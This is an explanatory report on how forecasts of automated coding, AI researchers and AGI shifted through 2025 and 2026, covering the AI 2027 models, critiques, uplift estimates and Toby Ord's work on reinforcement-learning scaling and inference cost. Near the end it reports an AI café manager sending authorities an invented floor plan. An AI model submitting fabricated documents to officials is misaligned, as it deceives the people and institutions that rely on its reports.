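They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the best scores over time, assuming a maximum of around 2.0 because the true maximum was unknown. The curve reached their saturation score of 1.5 in 2026. Lifland's 80% interval for saturation, from September 2025 to the start of 2031, was much wider than Jurkovic's, which ended in November 2026.

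An AI at this level would sometimes complete tasks lasting hours alone, but would still need a lot of supervision on a real eight-hour task. The forecasters therefore listed what else a superhuman coder would have to do, and estimated how many months each step would take at the 2024 pace of progress. The table gives their median estimates.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
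| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Many more agents than engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
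| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The first gap uses the same time-horizon trend as the other variant, so the two variants aren't independent. Most of the other gap estimates are close to guesses. Lifland's 80% interval for working without ready-made feedback ran from less than a month to almost four years. He and Jurkovic based that estimate on how much RE-Bench scores fell when an AI could no longer make many attempts and keep the best.

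If AI saturates RE-Bench in mid-2026, adding Lifland's 42.5 months for closing the gaps gives the start of 2030. His median for this variant was earlier, 2028, mainly because of the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up research while the gaps were closing. To close them all by mid-2028, progress would have to average almost twice its 2024 pace. Most of that speed-up had to come after saturation, because Jurkovic expected progress in algorithms at that point to be only 5% to 60% faster than in 2024, and algorithms accounted for about half of all progress.

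FutureSearch's median for this variant was 2032, although it expected AI to learn month-long tasks sooner than the others did. Schwarz pointed out that a system could saturate RE-Bench by handling tasks of about 500 lines of code in a controlled setting, which is far from doing all the coding at an AI company. FutureSearch allowed three times as long as Lifland for AI to learn to work without good feedback, and nearly four times as long for it to learn to handle large codebases.

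A commenter on the EA Forum also thought feedback was the main problem. The commenter argued that if language models don't generalise well, AI 2027 was predicting a weaker kind of coder, one that is reliable only when a program can check its work. The reply was that the milestone includes messy, open-ended engineering and that the model adds time for it. This clarifies what the milestone covers, but not whether six months was enough. In Greenblatt's experiments a year later, agents did months of work on software with good tests but still had poor research judgement. These results suggest that the forecasters were right to treat open-ended work as a separate obstacle and that FutureSearch had good reason to expect it to last.

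### The criticisms and corrections of 2025

The first corrections came within five weeks, on 7 May, when Lifland updated both variants in response to feedback. His median moved from 2027 to 2029 for the time-horizon variant and from 2028 to 2030 for benchmarks and gaps. The 90th percentile of his time-horizon forecast moved much further, from 2039 to 2052.

A much longer critique followed in June from a blogger who writes as titotal. Part of it concerned the option in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time needed for *n* doublings is then:

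wait = *T* · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Here *T* is the length of the first doubling. As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the wait never exceeds ten times *T*. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, at the end of 2028, whatever its starting length.

The model therefore gave too little weight to how capable AI was in 2025. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed only 15-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones. With Jurkovic's required horizon, the forecast date would move more than two years later if the doubling time were constant, but only about seven months later if it kept shrinking. Some acceleration is reasonable to expect, for the reasons Kokotajlo gave in his disagreement with Greenblatt. But it should depend on how long the tasks already are, and the model starts it immediately from any task length.

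The AI 2027 team accepted several of titotal's points:

- A graph they had posted on Twitter didn't closely match what their model typically produced when a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the scenario.
- They had used the gap between companies' internal and public models as an argument for accelerating growth, and they withdrew it.
- Their dates for saturating RE-Bench didn't fit the time-horizon trend. They agreed that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out of the second variant altogether.

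The AI 2027 forecasters defended the S-shaped curve. They admitted that they had guessed the maximum score, but thought this was better than not fitting a curve at all. By their calculation, moving the maximum by 0.25 changes the saturation date by only about half a year, so the guess was one of the less important weaknesses.

The criticisms weakened the model more than the scenario's date, because the team had nearly finished AI 2027 before METR published its time-horizon graph. The first variant could therefore support that date only after the fact.

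### How the forecasters lengthened their timelines in late 2025

In July, Lifland moved his median for AGI (meaning TED-AI) from 2031 to 2033. In its history of these forecasts, the AI Futures Project attributes the change to the corrections to the model and to "downlift", which presumably refers to METR's finding that month that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down. If AI was making some programmers slower, it was harder to argue that AI would soon speed up its own development.

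After OpenAI released o3 in April, someone asked Kokotajlo whether the new models and METR's latest measurements had changed his date. He said he would wait until the summer. If the time-horizon trend was really accelerating, that would be clear by then, and he would shorten his timelines. GPT-5 came out in August roughly on trend. After talking to Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly agreed with, Kokotajlo moved his median later, from 2028 to the end of 2029.

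By November, Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty, because events were moving somewhat more slowly than in AI 2027. Lifland moved from 2033 to 2035 the same month, mostly because of early results from the new timeline model. His December 2024 revision had also come mostly from his own calculations.

### The AI Futures Model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the two variants with a single simulation that runs from the present to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder (AC), which an AI company has reached when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland considers this milestone somewhat easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so the new date should have been slightly earlier if nothing else had changed.

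The simulation tracks effective compute, the amount of computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same capability with half the computation, effective compute doubles even though the company has bought no new chips. The simulation then works roughly like this:

1. Use METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires.
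2. Combine the labour of human programmers and AI agents into one total. As AI improves, it can do more of the coding tasks and the total grows.
3. Use this labour, together with computing power for experiments and judgement about which experiments to run, to calculate how quickly algorithms improve.
4. Add the new chips that companies buy, update effective compute, and repeat.

The old variants had estimated AI's help with research much more crudely. The new model calculated it at every stage, and the result was lower for the period before coding was fully automated. The AI Futures Project cites this change as a large part of the reason the date moved three to five years later. In the first variant, AI's help accounted for much of the difference between a plain extrapolation and 2027, so reducing it would have a big effect.

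Most of the three-to-five-year shift came from a change in how the forecasters modelled AI progress, rather than from a slowdown in 2025. The change was partly tied to evidence, as they had also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The builders' own forecasts changed less than the model's. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, only a few months later than in November, and Lifland's was the start of 2035. Lifland expected the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model's forecast, but AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's last stretch before AGI was too slow because it left out AI improving chip design and speeding up the rest of the economy.

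### Comparing events with the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project published a comparison of the pace of events with the pace in AI 2027. Across their measures, events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's speed. At that rate, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. But they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which would delay the transition unless AI compensated for the slowdown.

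The measures behind the 65% average varied widely. The project estimated that the speed-up from AI in research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted for that point. One critic objected that the average mainly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, which are poor measures of how useful AI is. The reply cited revenue, which was at 80% of the predicted level in February and later exceeded it.

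By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calculates that companies would have an automated coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's speed, or in early 2028 at 60%. These percentages depend on which predictions go into the average. For instance, the authors had included public concern about AI, their biggest miss, but later thought they should perhaps have left it out because public attention doesn't make AI advance faster.

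### Shorter timelines again in April and August 2026

The table shows how the forecasts changed from April 2025 onwards. Some rows forecast different milestones, so it is best to compare only rows with the same one.

| When | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
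| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, both forecasters moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, after three months with the new model. Unlike the December change, this one was largely a response to data. One reason was Time Horizon 1.1, a revision of METR's measure that added longer tasks, removed flawed ones, and showed a steeper recent trend. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024.

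The forecasters still relied on time horizons, a measure they trusted less and less. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about how quickly the trend should accelerate. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead therefore added two other ways to estimate the date.

Their favourite uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1:

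wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. This puts the automated coder in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on the current uplift, and estimates of it varied widely. In an internal survey from April 2026, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4. METR's study had found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Keeping Kokotajlo's other figures but using an uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029. Using an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the surveys also suggested, gives May 2027.

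The other new method extrapolates revenue. The leading AI company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters guessed how much a company would earn when it had an automated coder, then calculated when AI would reach the corresponding score. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers, so it measures coding ability less directly than uplift does.

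All three methods and the comparison with AI 2027 gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. I would be cautious about giving this agreement much weight, because the same person chose the inputs for each method. The authors admit that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he set his inputs.

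Lifland's forecast remained about two years later than Kokotajlo's. He expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes, as the first one had, and thought a shortage of training data could slow progress. He noted that his April 2025 median of 2030 for a superhuman coder now looked better than his model's earlier date. His 80% interval for the automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's ended in April 2030. When one reader asked which future events would settle the disagreement, the authors named none, and one of them admitted that the gap was causing increasing "angst".

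In August, the three authors also changed the question slightly by assuming that AI development goes as fast as is technically possible. Until then, they had never agreed on whether to allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing it down. This change alone would make the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown.

Another reader asked whether OpenAI's Astra model had influenced the forecasts. It hadn't, because the forecasters already expected more powerful models every few months. By 2026, a single announcement like o3's was no longer enough to change their dates.

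### The November 2026 update

METR's investigation of Anthropic did move them, less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate to infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. The August model had given this less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets. In February the speed-up had been one of the measures furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, but now it was five months ahead.

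The update focuses on a milestone called the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A company has reached SAR when it would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029. By the update, all the authors thought it would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slowed development. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

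They tried several methods:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on how they treat uncertainty in the inputs.
- Extending the speed-up that Anthropic's employees report gives mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated gives late 2027.
- Comparing the speed-up with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already helping a year earlier.
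- Running the August model and keeping only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 gives February 2027.

The last result deserves the least weight. It comes from the model's most extreme cases, since fewer than one in 25 simulations had such a large speed-up. The authors think the model went wrong somewhere but couldn't establish where, and keeping only a few simulations doesn't correct a mistake they all share. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because this meant the speed-up had been growing less steeply than in most of the simulations they had kept.

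The simpler methods agree more closely, but nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself. They extrapolate uncertain evidence from one company in different ways. At the low end of METR's range, AI would provide a speed-up of only about 1.24 times, which would remove most of the reason for the revision.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the update but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He also thought forecasters should have made a large part of this revision months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving internally.

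The August forecast gives this complaint some support. Kokotajlo knew that Anthropic's employees had reported a fourfold speed-up in coding, but he used a figure of 2 because he expected them to exaggerate. By Greenblatt's formula, METR's central estimate implies an almost fourfold gain for research staff as a whole. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey was about coding in April and METR's estimate was about overall progress in October. Still, if METR is right, the employees' answers predicted the later gain better than Kokotajlo's figure did.

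## 80,000 Hours: an explanation of the 2025 reversal and its partial retraction

The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines in late 2025 largely because it had rebuilt its model. That can't explain why so many other people became less convinced that AGI was near, so 80,000 Hours looked for a more general reason. Earlier that year, 80,000 Hours had made a detailed case for AGI by 2030.

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote that case, starting with how quickly company leaders had shortened their dates. In autumn 2024, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said AGI could be as little as ten years away, and by January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected powerful AI in two or three years. Todd thought these leaders were probably too optimistic, but that there was enough evidence to take them very seriously.

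Todd extrapolated four sources of progress: larger pretrained models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking, and better scaffolding for agents. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, and better algorithms made it go about three times further each year, so effective compute grew about twelvefold a year. Over the five years from GPT-4 to 2028, that compounds to roughly 250,000-fold. Todd's own figure was 300,000-fold, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

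Reasoning models seemed to have the most room to improve. DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on the reinforcement learning for R1, and larger companies could spend a thousand times more. A model's correct solutions could also help train a better one, which could then solve harder problems. Todd thought this probably explained the leaders' new confidence, and noted that Altman's change of tone coincided with o3. He expected AI might complete projects of several weeks without help by 2028.

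Todd's argument also depended on the new skills spreading beyond problems with checkable answers. He saw early signs of this spread in o1's better legal reasoning, but called its extent a crucial question. He also expected money, chips and other inputs to run short around 2030, so either AGI would arrive by about then or progress would slow a lot. On this view, if one of the four sources ran out early, a forecaster might have to move the AGI date well into the 2030s.

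### Why dates lengthened

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought that several of these hopes had faded during 2025. In an episode recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, gave three technical reasons:

- Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code hadn't made models good at messier work, such as booking a flight or organising an event. People had expected it to, because training models to follow instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for.
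- More than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models seemed to come from longer thinking. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking to a minute of it, but there weren't enough chips to give ordinary questions 10 or 100 minutes.
- Reinforcement learning used computing power so inefficiently that companies couldn't scale it up another thousandfold.

He added some older worries that had become more prominent. Models don't keep learning on the job as a new employee does. Writing code is only part of the work at AI companies, and each improvement is harder to find than the last, so AI help might only keep research from slowing down.

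A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that the lack of generalisation had lengthened their timeline, because it closed off one route to very rapid progress. Greenblatt had reasoned similarly after GPT-5. The arguments about thinking time and inefficient training came mainly from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University.

### Longer thinking or better thinking

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the two ways reasoning models had improved. He compared the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming that Anthropic had made the newer model by adding reinforcement learning to the older one.

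He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, and on a logarithmic scale they lay close to a straight line. He could use that line to estimate what the model would score if it wrote only as much as the older one. If this estimate is higher than the older model's score, the difference is the gain from better thinking at the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from thinking longer.

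| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, a practice mathematics exam | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the newer model produced up to 30 times as many tokens as the older one. Ord cared about the split between reinforcement learning and extra tokens because a company pays for the training once but for the tokens every time someone asks a question.

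These results cover one pair of models on three math and science tests. Two Epoch AI researchers had earlier used the same pair and estimated the split at about half and half. But even with its thinking mode turned off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, which Ord's method corrects for.

The "longer thinking" column also partly reflects training, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use long chains of thought. Several AI researchers raised a related objection with Wiblin, and 80,000 Hours added it to the written version in February 2026. Older models almost never completed software tasks that take people more than about ten minutes, however long the models were allowed to think. Newer ones could often do tasks that take people hours, so reinforcement learning had raised the limit on what models could do at all.

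### Why the early gains were cheap

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord examined how much compute further reinforcement learning would need. He used charts from OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed that letting o1 think for about 100 times longer raised its AIME score from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through training alone would take 10,000 times more training. OpenAI's chart for o3 showed a similar result, with a 10,000-fold increase in training raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

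As a rule of thumb, multiplying reinforcement learning by *k* helps about as much as multiplying thinking time by √*k*, so a tenfold increase in training helps about as much as a threefold increase in thinking time.

This was still worthwhile at first, because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If pretraining takes 1 unit of computation and reinforcement learning takes *r*, the total is 1 + *r*. The table shows how the total changes each time *r* grows tenfold.

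| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training computation | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| from 0.01 to 0.1 | from 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| from 0.1 to 1 | from 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| from 1 to 10 | from 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| from 10 to 100 | from 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

The increase in each row should bring roughly the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to the cost of training and the last multiplies it by nine. Ord therefore considered the early gains a one-off. He thought the step from o1 to o3 might have been as cheap as the first increase. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its Grok 4 model already used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected the other leading companies to have room for perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase.

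He also estimated that matching a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which needed about 100 times more pretraining, would take roughly 1,000 times more thinking or a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that increase in reinforcement learning would mean replacing each chip in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size.

OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axes showing computation in the o1 charts, and most of the evidence comes from one mathematics exam. The estimate also assumes that companies will keep using the same training methods. Better methods would get more out of each unit of computation, as 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its February update.

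Wiblin's most striking number, that reinforcement learning might be only a millionth as efficient as pretraining, has a different origin. Ord derived it in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) from how much information a model receives during training. In pretraining, every token gives the model something to learn from, about 3 bits in the later stages. In reinforcement learning on a pass-or-fail task, the model finds out only whether the whole attempt succeeded. If its chance of success is *p*, the result contains this many bits:

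H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and less than half a bit when *p* is 10%. An attempt at a task as long as o3's time horizon might take a million tokens, so the model gets at most a millionth of a bit per token. The chains of thought used to train models like o1 were probably closer to 10,000 tokens. For those, pretraining provides about 30,000 times as much information per token, not millions of times as much.

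These ratios compare only upper limits on how much a model could learn. Ord warned that the bits aren't equally valuable, since knowing whether you solved a problem is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. Wiblin presented the number as an estimate of "compute efficiency", which is a stronger claim than the calculation supports.

Ord also hypothesized that this lack of information might explain why the new skills hadn't spread. Training DeepMind's early game-playing agents to a superhuman level at one Atari game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining covers almost every subject people write about, while reinforcement learning may produce great depth in a few.

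### Whether AI agents were getting too expensive

Wiblin also warned that some AI agents now cost about as much per hour as a human software engineer. He relied on a METR chart that Ord had analysed in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* The chart shows how a model's time horizon grows as METR lets it spend more on each task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get a cost per hour of human work. For GPT-5, this was about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as for a human engineer. For o3, it was $350 an hour at the model's full horizon of an hour and a half.

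If costs per hour keep rising like this, the time-horizon trend becomes misleading, because AI could do longer tasks in principle but nobody would pay for it. Ord called his evidence moderate. He was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than others, and suspected that METR's provisional prices for them, based on o1, were several times too high.

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt objected that a bigger task takes more work for anyone. Suppose an engineer charges $120 an hour. If one model does a one-hour task for $4 and its successor does a four-hour task for $16, the cost has quadrupled, but each model still costs about 3% of what the engineer would. Greenblatt would call it inference scaling only if the cost rose as a share of the human cost, for instance if the successor needed $160 for the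 four-hour task. He suspected that most of the progress in 2025 came without a rise in that share. The gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad were probably an exception, since they relied partly on much more inference compute.

Greenblatt had illustrated his argument with invented data. Anders Cairns Woodruff then tested the argument for Redwood Research using METR's published results. For each model, Woodruff took the completed tasks near the model's time horizon and divided the cost of the AI's work by the cost of a person's. The typical ratio for leading models was about 3%, and it hadn't risen as time horizons grew.

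Woodruff also asked how fast the time horizon would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a fixed share of the human cost. The horizon doubled about every three months with no limit, with a limit of a quarter, and even with a limit of one thirty-second. Expensive successes therefore can't account for most of the trend.

The two analyses differ mainly in how they calculate hourly cost. A model's 50% horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method uses a budget large enough for those long tasks but divides it by the shorter horizon. In Woodruff's data, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method implies a budget of more than $10. Woodruff found that Ord's method overstated the hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across models.

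This is a good reason to reject the claim that METR's trend was becoming unaffordable. It doesn't refute Ord's October findings, because those concern how a model improves on the same question. A model can improve on a given exam question mostly by thinking longer, and still do increasingly long software tasks for 3% of an engineer's pay. Woodruff's results also don't show that reinforcement learning will be cheap to scale.

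The 3% figure covers only successful attempts. When Woodruff included failures, the ratios rose noticeably for o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed attempts were also expensive. Retrying doesn't always help. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin later repeated METR's rule of thumb that a model with a 50% success rate always solves about a third of the tasks, sometimes solves another third, and never solves the rest. A reader of Greenblatt's post added that much of the work in real engineering is discovering what the task is. An AI that doesn't know the company or its users may try many more wrong approaches, so its costs could rise faster there than on METR's tidy tasks.

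Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, published in February 2026, raised a separate objection. Ord had looked only at models that were the best available when they came out, but the price of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly afterwards. 80,000 Hours put the fall at five- to tenfold a year. Wiblin had already given an extreme example in January. OpenAI's December 2024 result on ARC-AGI had cost about $4,500 a puzzle, and a year later the company matched it for $11.

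### Whether progress had sped up

Wiblin never thought that progress had stopped. In January he cited Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as before, rising from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found a 40% acceleration in the growth of METR's time horizon from October 2024.

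Wiblin wondered whether the longer-term graph might really be a straight line, since there were few data points from 2022 and 2023. The published intervals support his doubt. GPT-3.5, from March 2022, has a score of 119 with an interval from 104 to 122, a width of about 18 points, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is only 7 points wide. GPT-3.5's interval also extends much further below its score than above it. If the earliest models were weaker than their scores suggest, progress before 2024 was faster and the acceleration smaller.

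April 2024 is also five months before o1-preview was released, so reasoning models can't have started an acceleration on that date. But the exact date is uncertain too, and Epoch AI later fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models instead. Since September 2024, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

In an April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. WeirdML had only about a year of earlier data, so a modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, so the acceleration is compatible with Wiblin's claim that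 the gains hadn't spread to messy work.

### The July 2026 follow-up

By the time Wiblin published his explanation in January, opinion had already changed. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November, and over the following weeks many programmers found that they could leave it to work alone on sizeable projects. In the follow-up, recorded on 3 July, Wiblin said the January piece "might just be the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

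Because of Woodruff's analysis, he withdrew much of what he had said about thinking time. He no longer expected its cost to hold back AI much in the next few years, though he didn't treat one study of one benchmark as final. Based on the 3% figure, companies could also let AI think about 30 times longer on important work before it cost as much as the person it replaced. That would give a one-off improvement, perhaps a small one.

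Wiblin's dates for fully automated AI research and development came forward by about a year.

| His judgement | In January 2026 | In July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be shocked | 2027 | 2026 |
| Imaginable | 2028 | 2027 |
| Plausible | 2029–2030 | 2028 |

The wait until the first "plausible" year halved, from almost three years to one and a half. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s. He gave five reasons for the earlier dates:

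- Useful AI agents had arrived about a year sooner than he would have guessed.
- Revenue had grown even faster than expected. Anthropic's had reached an annualised $47 billion in May.
- Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research, and that Claude wrote 80% of the code it merged.
- Claude Mythos Preview had moved capabilities about three months ahead of schedule.
- Longer thinking was less expensive than he had believed.

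These reasons overlap, since revenue grew partly because the agents had become useful. Wiblin was also cautious about Anthropic's evidence. When the company picked cases where its researchers thought they had taken a wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time, but AI did better only 20% of the time in cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

Mythos didn't seem to speed up progress permanently either. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, it brought six months of progress in three, but the pace returned to normal over the next two months. Wiblin thought the jump most likely came from Anthropic pretraining a much larger model than before, so similar jumps might follow every year or two.

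AI's poor performance at messy real-world work was the only consideration that pointed towards later dates. The company Andon Labs had put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also sent the authorities an invented floor plan and ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them. After two months, the café's bank balance had fallen from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so Wiblin counted the experiment as a partial success. He couldn't tell whether AI was improving more slowly at this kind of work than at coding, because no test measured both on the same scale.

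METR's time horizon had grown about as fast as he expected, so it didn't change his dates. He was unsure what to make of an OpenAI model disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry, because he already expected AI to become superhuman at mathematics.

### How well the explanation holds up

Wiblin had admitted in January that he wasn't very confident in his reasoning. AI companies had always scaled up one method until the returns fell, and then found another. He couldn't tell whether they would manage it again.

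AI companies apparently went back to scaling up pretraining. Ord had started from the observation that pretraining had stalled, but Mythos was probably a much larger pretrained model. Ord could therefore be right that reinforcement learning scales poorly, and Wiblin could still have been wrong to suggest that progress would slow in 2026. In July, Wiblin reported that the faster trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index was continuing.

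There is some evidence that progress slowed at higher reliability. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the 80% time horizon grew very quickly up to o3, then slowed to roughly its earlier pace. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates. If so, part of the gain from reinforcement learning may have been a one-off after all, at least on METR's tasks.

Whether or not the arguments were correct, the timing is a problem for Wiblin's account of why people changed their minds in 2025. The essays he relied on came out between October and December, but Greenblatt and Kokotajlo had lengthened their timelines in August, and by then the Metaculus date for general AI was already later than it had been in December 2024. Ord had written earlier about the cost of longer thinking, and others could have noticed the same problem themselves. But Greenblatt, Kokotajlo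 and Lifland mainly cited the pace of new models and corrections to their own forecasts.

The failure of skills to spread beyond checkable tasks fits the timing better, because anyone using the models could notice it during the year. Wiblin didn't withdraw this reason, but he became less sure about it. In January, he attributed any improvement in AI agents to Anthropic training them specifically for such work. By July, he listed how much skills spread from checkable tasks among the four biggest uncertainties about AGI, and said AI companies might know more but weren't publishing it.
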